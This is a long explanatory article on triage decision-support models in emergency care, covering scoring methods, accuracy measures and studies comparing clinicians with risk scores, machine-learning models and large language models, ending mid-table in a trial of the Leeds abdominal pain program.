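# Algorithmic triage in hospitals and why clinicians may reject a model that outperforms them

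## Hospital triage and the models that rank patients

Triage is sorting patients by urgency to decide which of them a hospital treats first, and where. Since the 1970s researchers have built computer programs and risk scores to help with it. In many tests these tools have matched or beaten doctors' judgement, but doctors have often not used them. *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument* (Corey and Merenstein, 1987) describes one such case, at a Pittsburgh community hospital in the mid-1980s. When use of a heart score was optional, emergency doctors there used it on 2 of 71 eligible patients, although its predicted risks had closely tracked the rate of heart trouble in that same hospital.

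### Sorting patients at the door

Most people who come to an emergency department see a triage nurse before they see a doctor. The nurse takes a short history, looks the patient over, usually measures the vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation) and assigns an urgency level, commonly from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Two emergency physicians devised the main scale used in the United States, the Emergency Severity Index, in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts its use at 94% of American emergency departments.

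The index consists of four questions in a fixed order. A patient who needs a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing, is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will use: two or more make level 3, one makes level 4, and none makes level 5. Three blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets, splints and tetanus shots do not count. Last, the nurse checks the vital signs against a table. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to reconsider and perhaps move the patient to a more urgent level.

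The lower levels of the index reflect expected workload as much as danger. Unlike the American index, the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales set a time for each level within which a doctor should see the patient. All four depend on the nurse's judgement. Research cited in the handbook puts nurses' accuracy on the high-risk question at about 43%. The handbook also describes colleagues pressing triage nurses to downgrade patients because the department is full, and calls the practice dangerous.

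The doctor later decides whether the patient goes to intensive care, an ordinary ward, a short stay for observation, or home. Most patients go home. Across 21 hospitals of the Californian health system Kaiser Permanente, an average of 12.3% of emergency patients were admitted and 1.3% went to intensive care (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*). The older tools in this history mostly concern the doctor's decision, while the newer ones mostly concern the nurse's.

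Either decision can under-triage a patient, ranking them as less urgent than their condition warrants, or over-triage them, ranking them as more urgent. Sax and colleagues studied 5.3 million adult visits and compared the urgency level the nurse assigned with the drugs, procedures and tests each patient went on to receive. By that standard, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits, over-triaged 28.9%, and recognised about two in three critically ill patients. The standard is demanding because it assumes the nurse could have known when the patient arrived everything they would later need. Some of the under-triage was foreseeable, though. Under-triaged patients were often identified by their later treatment with concentrated glucose, which is given for dangerously low blood sugar, and pharmacy records already showed that more than half of these patients were taking insulin or a similar diabetes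 drug.

Under-triage is the more dangerous error for the patient, because someone with sepsis or a heart attack can die waiting. Over-triage does the patient less direct harm but takes a bed, a nurse and a round of tests away from somebody else. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* reports that the American College of Surgeons has suggested acceptable rates in trauma care of 5% for under-triage and 25% to 35% for over-triage. Stephen Gehlbach, a physician whose commentary appeared alongside Corey and Merenstein's study, thought this imbalance between the errors partly explained the resistance to scores. He wrote that doctors would far rather admit too many patients than miss a diagnosis, and that most of the available scores pointed towards doing less.

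### Four kinds of model

All the tools here are decision support, meaning they give clinicians a score or a recommendation and leave the decision to them. The tools differ in their inputs and outputs.

Bayesian programs are the oldest. The doctor enters the patient's history and examination findings, and the program uses the records of past patients to calculate the probability of each disease on a short list. It starts with how common each disease is, then adjusts for each finding in turn. If tenderness in the lower right of the abdomen were five times as common in appendicitis as in harmless abdominal pain (an invented ratio), finding it would multiply the odds of appendicitis, relative to harmless pain, by five. The next finding would multiply the odds again, provided the two findings were independent. The best-known program of this kind came from Leeds and covered seven causes of abdominal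 pain (Hasman, 1999, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*). *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial in British hospitals of a version that drew on 6,000 past patients from 13 countries. The program gave probabilities for diagnoses and no urgency level, but the choice between operating on patients, watching them and sending them home depends heavily on the diagnosis.

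Statisticians fit a logistic risk score once to data from past patients. Doctors can then use it without consulting those cases, because it needs only a handful of inputs, each with a fixed weight. The Pittsburgh score used four items from the patient's history and three from the electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. It gave a probability, between 4% and 90%, of acute cardiac ischemia, meaning a heart attack or unstable angina. Doctors calculated it on a paper form in 30 to 60 seconds. *An on-line computerized ECG program* (1989) describes a later version built into the ECG machine, so that the probability came with the tracing.

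The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Take an invented score for the risk that a patient will need intensive care. The total starts at −4.0. Add 0.8 if the patient is over 65, 0.7 for arrival by ambulance, 1.0 for a heart rate above 110 and 1.5 for an oxygen saturation below 92%. A 70-year-old arrives by ambulance with a heart rate of 118 and a saturation of 95%, so the total is

−4.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 1.0 = −1.5

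The logistic formula turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) = 1 / (1 + e^1.5) ≈ 0.18

The patient has an 18% risk. A recommendation also needs a threshold, the risk above which the hospital admits, escalates or treats. If the hospital has set it at 10%, the recommendation is to escalate. If the patient's heart rate had been 105, the total would have been −2.5, the risk 7.6%, and the recommendation to wait. A nurse looking at the patient might reasonably wonder why a difference of 13 heartbeats a minute should change the recommendation.

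Machine-learning models also learn from past records, but from many more of them and with fewer restrictions. The weight a model gives to a fast pulse can depend on the patient's age, the complaint and everything else in the record, and nobody can work out the result on paper. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, 2026) describes a model in daily use at three American emergency departments; some of the study's authors work for the vendor. The model uses a patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems to estimate the probabilities of critical care or death in hospital, of emergency surgery, and of admission. It applies thresholds to the first two probabilities to recommend level 1 or 2, and uses the probability of admission to sort the remaining patients into levels 3 to 5. The nurse gets the level within seconds, with a short explanation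 in plain language. Patients at levels 4 and 5 commonly go to a fast-track area, while those at level 3 tend to face a long wait. After the departments introduced the tool, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in those departments may account for some of the rise.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read what the patient told the nurse and what the doctor wrote down, which the other models mostly leave out. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes a test at the University of California, San Francisco, in which researchers gave GPT-4 the symptoms of two patients at a time. The model, which newer ones have long since surpassed, picked the more urgent patient in 89% of 10,000 pairs. Choosing between two patients is easier than assigning an urgency level to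 one, and each pair matched a serious condition with a less urgent one.

A language model can also be one component of a larger system. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, 2026) describes a system in Lille that combined transcripts of nurses' interviews with vital signs. A small French language model processed the text, and a conventional machine-learning model assigned the triage level. The main result, 90% agreement with a panel of senior doctors, deserves little weight. Only 657 of 73,236 visits had usable recordings, and four of those patients were in the most urgent level. The system was also perfect on the cases it had trained on but right only about half the time on cases held back for checking, a gap that indicates overfitting, where a model has memorised its examples. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*,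 a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, found that generative models also tend to over-triage.

### Measuring accuracy

A model may be accurate in some senses of the word but not in others. The table shows 1,000 imaginary patients whom a model has sorted into five risk groups. Sixty of them turn out to be urgent. For each row, the last two columns show what happens if the hospital sets its threshold there and flags everyone at or above it.

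| Predicted risk | Patients | Urgent | Not urgent | Sensitivity with threshold here | Specificity with threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 594 | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 190 | 90% | 63% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 73% | 83% |
| 30% | 80 | 24 | 56 | 57% | 93% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 17% | 99% |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients whom the model flags. With the threshold at 10%, it flags 44 of the 60 urgent patients, or 73%, and misses 16. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it leaves unflagged, here 784 of 940, or 83%. Even so, 156 of the 200 flags, or 78%, are false alarms. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 5%, the same model misses only 6 urgent patients but raises 346 false alarms.

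The AUC, short for area under the curve, measures ranking without reference to any threshold. Pick one urgent and one non-urgent patient at random: the AUC is the probability that the model gave the urgent patient the higher risk, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the table it comes to 0.85. (The San Francisco test with pairs of patients measured much the same thing.)

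Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. The imaginary model is perfectly calibrated; for example, of the 100 patients it puts at 10% risk, 10 are urgent. If every prediction were doubled, the order of the patients would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.85. But patients whose true risk is 5% would be labeled 10%, and a hospital with a 10% threshold would flag 400 people instead of 200. Conversely, a model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 6% would be perfectly calibrated overall but useless for triage.

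The Pittsburgh score leaned towards that second failure. Its calibration was good, with a correlation of 0.925 between predicted and actual numbers of ischemia cases, but Corey and Merenstein called its ability to separate sick patients from well ones "only moderate", because it could catch nearly all the true cases only by raising many false alarms. The published evidence for recent models is strongest on ranking. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and got an AUC of 0.874 for critical illness or deterioration. They warn that such a figure does not show that a model does better at the thresholds that matter in care, and they found the reporting of calibration incomplete. They also modelled AI-assisted triage under assumed thresholds and estimated 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses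 and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. A crowded department might be less willing to accept that trade than one with empty beds.

### Three meanings of rejection

People who write about clinicians "rejecting" a model may have any of three events in mind, and the evidence for each looks different.

A clinician may never look at the advice. Doctors never worked out the score for 69 of the 71 Pittsburgh patients, so they were not disagreeing with it, and a more accurate score would have made no difference to those patients. Adams and colleagues recorded use of the abdominal pain program in 75.1% of possible cases and remarked that the few doctors hostile to it "ignored it".

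An override is a decision to act against the model's recommendation after reading it. The nurses in Levin's three departments can override the model whenever they like. An override leaves two judgements on the same patient, so researchers can later check which was closer to the truth. Sometimes it will be the clinician's, because the clinician had private information, meaning facts about the patient that the model lacked, such as a grey face or a daughter who says that her father is never like this. A usage figure alone can confuse overriding a score with not looking at it. Doctors who open the score for every patient and overrule it half the time follow the advice in half of cases. So do doctors who open it for half their patients and always follow it, but only the first group disagrees with the advice.

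Withdrawal happens when a hospital stops using the tool. Corey and Merenstein interviewed the six doctors who had used the heart score most, and all six said that its use should end with the study. After withdrawal, no later patient benefits from the advice, including those whose clinicians would have followed it. The hospital also can't count the patients the score would have caught or the false alarms it would have raised, because nobody calculates it anymore.

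## What it means for a model to beat clinicians on average

Ignoring, overriding or withdrawing a model leaves patients worse off only where its advice was better than the clinician's judgement. Psychologists were arguing about how often a formula's advice is better well before hospital wards had computers. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' forecasts with a formula's, on questions such as which students would do badly and which parolees would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

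Meehl was comparing ways of combining facts, regardless of who had collected them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as a person weighing the facts informally, perhaps after discussing the case with colleagues. The mechanical method is a fixed procedure, such as an equation. An equation can include a nurse's impression that a patient looks ill as easily as it can include a pulse rate.

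William Grove and four colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average, mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than clinicians' predictions. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the remaining half or so, the two were about equally accurate, so a doctor who preferred personal judgement in those settings would have lost very little accuracy. The pattern held regardless of the clinicians' experience.

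Grove and Meehl counted eight studies in which the clinicians clearly won. These studies had no subject or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed the results to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formula. But extra information did not always help. In the 2000 analysis, clinicians did relatively worse when they could draw on an interview with the person. Few of the 136 studies concerned emergency care. The best-known medical example is the Leeds abdominal pain program, which outperformed the hospital's own doctors in the early 1970s.

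### Nurses and a model at six New York hospitals

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, made at the triage desk in New York's Mount Sinai health system. Over two months in 2024, 574 triage nurses answered an extra yes-or-no question about whether the hospital would admit each adult patient, covering 46,912 visits. A machine-learning model trained on records from a set of 1.8 million visits made its own prediction from the patient's age, vital signs, past diagnoses and earlier visits, as well as the nurse's urgency rating and written note.

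The nurses were right 81.6% of the time, and the model was right 85.4% of the time with a threshold of 30%, meaning it predicted admission for every patient whose estimated probability was at least 30%. The table also gives the results at other thresholds, and its last row shows a hypothetical rule that predicts "no" for every patient. The nurses' error counts are approximate.

| Who predicts | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Admissions missed | False alarms |
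|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 85.7% | 3,200 | 5,400 |
| Model, threshold 10% | 64.7% | 94.3% | 57.6% | 516 | 16,026 |
| Model, threshold 30% | 85.4% | 70.8% | 88.9% | 2,668 | 4,195 |
| Model, threshold 50% | 86.7% | 45.3% | 96.7% | 4,986 | 1,230 |
| Model, threshold 90% | 81.3% | 3.9% | 100.0% | 8,769 | 14 |
| "No" for everyone | 80.6% | 0% | 100% | 9,123 | 0 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here. The hospitals admitted only about one patient in five, so a rule that always answers "no" comes within a percentage point of the nurses' accuracy. With its threshold at 90%, the model misses 96% of admissions and still nearly matches their accuracy. The better evidence for the model is in the 30% row, where it misses roughly 540 fewer admissions than the nurses and raises roughly 1,200 fewer false alarms. It therefore does better than the nurses there no matter how a hospital weighs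 the two kinds of error.

Comparing accuracy between hospitals is even more misleading. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues, 2025) examined 134,891 visits to a community emergency department in Ontario, where nurses had been answering much the same question for five years. The nurses were 85.8% accurate, slightly above the New York model, but they identified only 36.6% of the admissions. Predicting that no patient would be admitted would have been 86.3% accurate. The nurses weren't trained to make these predictions, and nothing in the department depended on them, so their sensitivity may understate what they could do if the predictions were used.

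In the Ontario data, performance also varied widely between nurses. Among those who had made at least 50 predictions, accuracy was mostly between 77% and 97%, and sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100%. Some of that variation must come from luck and differences in patients. Even so, a model that outperforms the average nurse in a department does not necessarily outperform the nurse on duty.

Nover and colleagues also tried combining nurse and model by adding the nurse's answer to the model's as a vote. The combination was 86.2% accurate, against 86.7% for the model alone at the 50% threshold. A good deal of nursing judgement was already in the model's prediction, because its inputs included the nurse's note and the nurse's urgency level, which was among its strongest single predictors. The result therefore doesn't show that the nurses had nothing to add. A yes-or-no vote also gives a guess the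 same weight as a firm conviction. In an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues, which Nover and colleagues cite, nurses did worse than a simple score overall but better than the score when they felt confident.

### Second opinions on 76 patients in Boston

The most prominent recent comparison tested a large language model on diagnosis. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used the written records of 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital. They gave the records to two experienced doctors and to OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since replaced. The model and each doctor listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. The table shows how many lists contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

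| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing which came from a machine, and they could rarely tell. The design is careful and the model's lead at triage is real, but it amounts to nine patients over one doctor and thirteen over the other.

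*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint, gives more detail about the method. *Science* later published the paper without "superhuman" in the title. All the patients in the sample were admitted to a general medical ward or medical intensive care and none were sent home, so the study does not measure false alarms, which make up most triage errors. o1 outperformed specialists in internal medicine, who do not normally work at the triage desk. In a separate test on teaching cases, an early version of o1 did not list significantly more of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss than practising doctors did.

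In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critic writing as allenlimd notes that o1's lead shrinks as the same doctors and model get more information about the same patients. By admission, o1 is just two patients ahead of the better doctor. The critic infers that the model's advantage lies where information is sparse. But the lead may also shrink because the later records, according to the preprint, included the treating doctors' own reasoning and plans, so by admission both the model and the doctors could get part of the answer from the record. The triage records contained much less of this.

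allenlimd is on firmer ground about the paper's most-quoted figures, 89% for the model against 34% for doctors, which come from five written cases on how to manage a patient. The scoring mostly gave a point for each sensible step and took nothing away for needless ones. One question, on unexplained weight loss, had 22 items that could earn points. Long answers do well under such a scheme. A triage tool scored the same way would gain by over-triaging.

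### Ranking patients and deciding about them

Most studies of triage models report the AUC rather than accuracy or lists of diagnoses. Ashour and El-Banna's pooled AUC of 0.874 is an average over four models and does not include clinicians' performance. The same four studies also reported an AUC for conventional triage, and the model's was higher every time: 0.894 against 0.797, 0.860 against 0.740, 0.876 against 0.768, and 0.861 against 0.796. The models predicted critical care or deterioration, which is closer to urgency than admission is. One of the four studies, *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019), used nine years of a national survey of American emergency visits. Ashour and El-Banna estimate that a similar model in a new hospital would have an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92. They judged only one of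 the 14 prediction studies in their wider review to be at low risk of bias.

Some of a 0.1 lead in AUC comes from the form of the answer. The AUC of yes-or-no answers is the average of their sensitivity and specificity, which for the nurses at Mount Sinai was 0.75. The model's AUC was 0.894, but it would fall to 0.80 if its answers were also limited to yes or no, at its 30% threshold. That would remove about two-thirds of its apparent lead over the nurses.

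The five-level scales have the same problem in a milder form. More than half of the Mount Sinai patients were at level 3 of the Emergency Severity Index, which treats them all as tied. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* (2026) also points out that the index was meant to set priorities, not to forecast where a patient ends up. A finer ranking is useful if the hospital acts on it, for instance to decide whom to call next from a full waiting room. If the hospital only compares each score with one threshold, it discards most of that finer ranking.

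Ashour and El-Banna warn that a high AUC does not establish superiority at the threshold used in care. This is also because the AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would choose. One model may be better when a hospital tolerates few false alarms, and another when it insists on missing almost nobody. At Mount Sinai, catching 94% of admissions with the model would have meant accepting 16,026 false alarms. Nobody asked the nurses to aim for 94%, so we don't know how they would have done at that target.

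### How often the clinician is right when the two disagree

A clinician deciding whether to follow a model needs to know which of them tends to be right when they disagree. Neither accuracy nor AUC gives this directly, but for a yes-or-no decision it can be calculated with a simple formula.

Let *d* be the share of patients on whom nurse and model disagree, and let *p* be the share of those disagreements in which the model is right. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the nurse is right in the remaining 1 − *p*. When they agree, they are right or wrong together. Call the share of patients on whom they agree and are right *a*. Then:

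model's accuracy = a + dp

nurse's accuracy = a + d(1 − p)

model's lead = d(2p − 1)

The patients on whom they agree drop out. Rearranging gives the model's share of the disagreements:

p = ½ + lead / 2d

At Mount Sinai, the model was more accurate than the nurses by 3.8 percentage points. If they disagreed on 15% of patients, the model was right in 0.5 + 0.038/0.30, or about 63%, of disagreements, and the nurse was right in the other 37%. The 15% is an assumption, and a different rate would change this split.

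| Share of patients on whom they disagree | Model right | Nurse right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 12% |
| 10% | 69% | 31% |
| 15% | 63% | 37% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 26% | 57% | 43% |

The bottom row is roughly what the published sensitivities and specificities imply if the nurses' mistakes and the model's were independent. Because the model reads the nurses' notes, their mistakes almost certainly overlap, so the true rate of disagreement is probably lower than 26%. It can't be lower than 3.8%, because the model's lead over the nurses requires at least that much disagreement.

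If *d* is 15%, a nurse who triages 60 patients in a shift would disagree with the model about nine of them and be right about three or four of those nine. Although the model would be wrong in those three or four cases, the nurse would still do better on average by following it every time.

Following the model every time does not give the highest possible accuracy, though. If the nurse overrode the model in exactly the cases where it was wrong, their joint accuracy would rise from 85.4% to about 91%. If the nurse overrode it only where it was right, accuracy would drop to 76%. Accuracy with real overrides would lie between these limits, depending on whether clinicians can tell when the model is wrong, which average accuracy does not measure.

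The formula treats a missed admission and a false alarm as equally bad. Readers who weigh them differently can apply it to admitted patients alone, using sensitivity instead of accuracy. The model led by 6.0 points on those patients, so if it and the nurse disagreed about 30% of them, the nurse was right in 40% of the disagreements. With five urgency levels, the formula has to change because the nurse and model can disagree and both be wrong. The model's lead is then *d* times the difference between its share of correct answers and the nurse's in the cases where they disagree.

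### Choosing what counts as right

The calculations above count a prediction of admission as right if the hospital went on to admit the patient. Admission is a doctor's decision that depends on how ill the patient is, but also on whether a bed is free and whether the patient has anyone at home. Record-keeping also mattered at Mount Sinai, where patients whom the emergency department kept for observation counted as not admitted. A model trained on such data learns to predict doctors' decisions, including their mistakes.

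For some purposes, a hospital does want to predict admission. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* presents the tool as a way to reserve beds early, and a patient needs a bed whatever the reason for the admission. Deciding whom to see first is a different task, as three invented patients illustrate. A woman of 84 is unhurt after a fall, but the hospital admits her because she lives alone and can't manage. A man of 30 has a severe allergic reaction, gets adrenaline within minutes and goes home six hours later. A man of 58 has a heart attack that the doctor mistakes for indigestion; he goes home, then returns two days later and is admitted to an ordinary ward. The table shows which patients would be classed as urgent on the first visit under each label.

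| Label | Woman, fall | Man, allergic reaction | Man, missed heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission that day | Urgent | Not urgent | Not urgent |
| Admission that day or within 30 days | Urgent | Not urgent | Urgent |
| Intensive care or death on the first visit | Not urgent | Not urgent | Not urgent |
| Panel of doctors reading the whole record | Not urgent | Urgent | Urgent |

Under the most common label, a model that put the woman ahead of both men would be scored as correct, and a nurse who fast-tracked the man with the allergic reaction would be recorded as over-triaging him.

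Armstrong and colleagues used something like the second row. They counted transfers, deaths in the department, and any return within 30 days that ended in admission. They included returns to catch patients whom the doctor should have kept the first time. The nurses' results hardly changed when they shortened the window to seven days or one day, or left returns out. That is reassuring about the choice of window and the decision to count returns, but these checks don't address the cases of the allergic man or the woman.

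Intensive care and death are closer to what triage is meant to prevent. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, a review, lists a Taiwanese model that predicted critical outcomes better than emergency physicians did, with an AUC of 0.874, and another that predicted severe illness with an AUC of 0.918, against 0.857 for the local five-level scale. A Portuguese model in the same review predicted death and cardiac arrest. These outcomes are rare, so even a very large dataset contains few examples. Admission to intensive care also depends on a clinician's decision and a free bed. Death is an imperfect measure too, because some patients die whatever the triage nurse does, and others live because someone treated them quickly. The allergic man belongs to the latter group, and a model that learns from outcomes alone will classify him as low-risk, which is an instance of confounding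 by treatment.

A researcher can instead score the model against the urgency level already in the record. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) did this for a language model on 10,030 past emergency cases. The model matched the recorded level in 57.5% of them, under-triaged 13.1% and over-triaged 29.5%. A version with added triage rules did worse, with 42.8% matching and 29.8% under-triaged. A model can never beat clinicians on this kind of test, because any difference from the recorded level counts as the model's error. The test can still expose a danger. Of the patients recorded as level 1, the better version put 67.1% at a less urgent level, nearly always level 2. Nurses do misjudge urgency, but they are unlikely to have been wrong about two-thirds of the patients they rated most urgent.

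Expert panels come closest to judging need, but they are slow and expensive, and their members disagree. The two doctors who graded the Boston lists gave the same score only 54% of the time before they settled their differences. They had earlier determined each patient's true diagnosis by reading the entire record, including follow-up visits, so their standard for triage drew on facts that nobody at the triage desk could have had. This hindsight does little to bias the comparison between the model and the doctors, but it lowers the scores of both, who may have been better at triage than they appear.

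### What a written case leaves out

The Boston doctors never met their patients and worked from the same text as o1. This makes the comparison a fair test of reasoning from text, but it leaves out whatever a doctor would have learnt by seeing the patient. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention signs such as how distressed a patient sounds. The Mount Sinai nurses did see their patients and the model still outperformed them, which is a stronger result in that respect, although the nurses could put what they saw into only one word.

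The models also depend on clinicians for their information. At Mount Sinai the software used a note that a nurse had written after looking at the patient and deciding what was worth recording. In Boston the triage text included the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. If the nurse failed to notice that a patient was confused, that fact would be missing from the model's input. These studies therefore compare a clinician with a model plus the clinician who supplied its information. None of them shows how well the model would perform if nurses came to rely on it and began to write less.

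Averages over written cases also don't show which patients the model gets wrong. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, said that o1's errors might be concentrated among older patients, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms, and that the paper offers no way to check. The study's 76 patients were probably too few to show this. A doctor who suspects that the model is weak on frail 85-year-olds therefore can't test that suspicion against any figure published in the study.

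A correct answer helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected in the same collection that the Boston task was to write a second opinion, with no patient to manage in real time. Brodeur and colleagues call it a proof of concept, since emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do at once and where to send the patient, often before they have a diagnosis. A model also gets the same score for a correct answer whether or not it changes the patient's care. If the model correctly suspects a lung clot at triage and the doctor would have ordered the same scan ten minutes later anyway, the patient gains ten minutes at most. If the doctor would have sent the patient home, acting on the model's answer could save the patient's life.

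Doctors also may not use a better answer even when they have it in front of them. Brodeur and colleagues reused six diagnostic cases from an earlier trial with 50 general physicians. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Doctors with the usual reference sources scored 74%, and doctors who could also consult GPT-4 scored 76%.

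## The abdominal pain program that British hospitals stopped using

British doctors used the Leeds abdominal pain program on real patients for about two decades, so its history shows how hospitals treat an accurate tool, which tests on written cases do not. F. T. (Tim) de Dombal, the surgeon who led the work, chose sudden abdominal pain because it was common, had few likely causes, and often led to an operation that settled the diagnosis.

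Under-triage of these patients can leave an inflamed appendix to burst, while over-triage can lead to an operation to remove a healthy one. In *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, a review for Britain's National Health Service, Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) estimated that about 50% of hospital patients with acute abdominal pain have no identified serious cause. Doctors call this non-specific abdominal pain, and much of the argument about the program is about how well they recognise it.

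### How the program calculated a diagnosis

De Dombal's team first needed findings that doctors could agree on. According to Hasman, they checked how consistently different doctors recorded each finding, dropped those that doctors interpreted very differently, and gave the rest exact definitions. They then recorded 42 attributes for each of 600 patients at two Leeds hospitals. Rodman says in *R2D2*, a podcast episode on the program's history, that 16% of all the patients in these records had appendicitis, compared with 60% of those whose pain had begun in the lower right of the abdomen.

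For a new patient, the program turned these records into probabilities by the Bayesian method. It calculated a product for each disease and divided it by the total for all the diseases, so that the probabilities added up to 100%:

P(disease given findings) = P(disease) × P(finding 1 given disease) × P(finding 2 given disease) × … ÷ total for all diseases

This example uses three diseases, two findings and invented figures. The patient has pain in the lower right abdomen and rebound tenderness, meaning it hurts more when the doctor's hand lifts off.

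| Disease | Share of past patients | Share with lower-right pain | Share with rebound tenderness | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.180 | 85% |
| Non-specific pain | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 14% |
| Inflamed gallbladder | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 1% |

The calculation goes wrong when findings are not independent. Suppose guarding, a tensing of the abdominal muscles, always accompanies rebound tenderness, and the doctor reports both. The extra finding adds no information, but the program multiplies by the same proportions again and raises the probability of appendicitis from 85% to 95%.

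The probability also depends on how common each diagnosis is at the hospital. If only 10% of patients have appendicitis and 80% have non-specific pain, the patient in the table has a 59% chance of appendicitis instead of 85%. The program could also only consider the diagnoses on its list. The original list did not include a burst ovarian cyst, so for a patient with one, the program would have divided 100% among diseases she didn't have.

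De Dombal's team also ran the program on doctors' own estimates instead of the recorded proportions, and it became significantly less accurate. Rodman describes how 12 doctors estimated the figures from experience and then saw some of their estimates next to the recorded figures. Most kept their own, even after learning which was which, and they switched to the recorded figure less than 5% of the time.

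### The Leeds trials

In 1971 the team compared the program with the surgeons at Leeds General Infirmary on 304 patients. A registrar, a surgeon still in training, examined each patient, and the researchers entered the findings into the computer. They withheld the program's answer from the surgeons at that stage so it would not influence treatment. Most of the final diagnoses came from an operation.

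| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Admitting doctor | 44.8% |
| House surgeon, the most junior (266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

The fairest comparison is with the registrars, who had the same information as the program. The program did better than the senior clinicians even though they often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. It recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior clinicians recognised 75. Six patients with appendicitis waited more than eight hours for surgery because the clinicians had first classed their pain as non-specific. The clinicians also diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who had non-specific pain, while the program did so in six.

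These results came from favourable conditions. The developers were testing their own program, in the city its data came from, on patients whom other doctors had already admitted to a surgical ward. Only eight of the 304 had a disease not on the list.

The trial ran until the end of July 1972 and included 552 patients. In 1974 de Dombal's team reported that the share of appendices that perforated before surgery fell from 36% before the trial to 4% during it. The figure gradually rose again after the trial ended. Rodman reports a similar fall in unnecessary operations, from 25% to 6% or 7%.

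For at least the first 304 patients, the surgeons made their initial decisions without seeing the program's answer, so its advice could not have improved those decisions. This is hard to reconcile with Rodman's conclusion that the program itself must have caused the improvement. The surgeons were working alongside researchers who wanted a precise history from every patient and would compare each diagnosis with the program's. That could have made the surgeons more careful, and the effect would fade once the researchers left.

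### Eight hospitals and 16,737 patients

By the 1980s the program ran on desktop computers such as the Apple IIe, and the hardware cost about £2,500 per hospital. Adams and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals with more than 250 doctors. They studied 4,075 patients before the hospitals began using the program and 12,662 afterwards.

| Measure | Before | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
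| Team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendices already perforated at surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Patients with non-specific pain admitted (three hospitals) | 40.9% | 26.3% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

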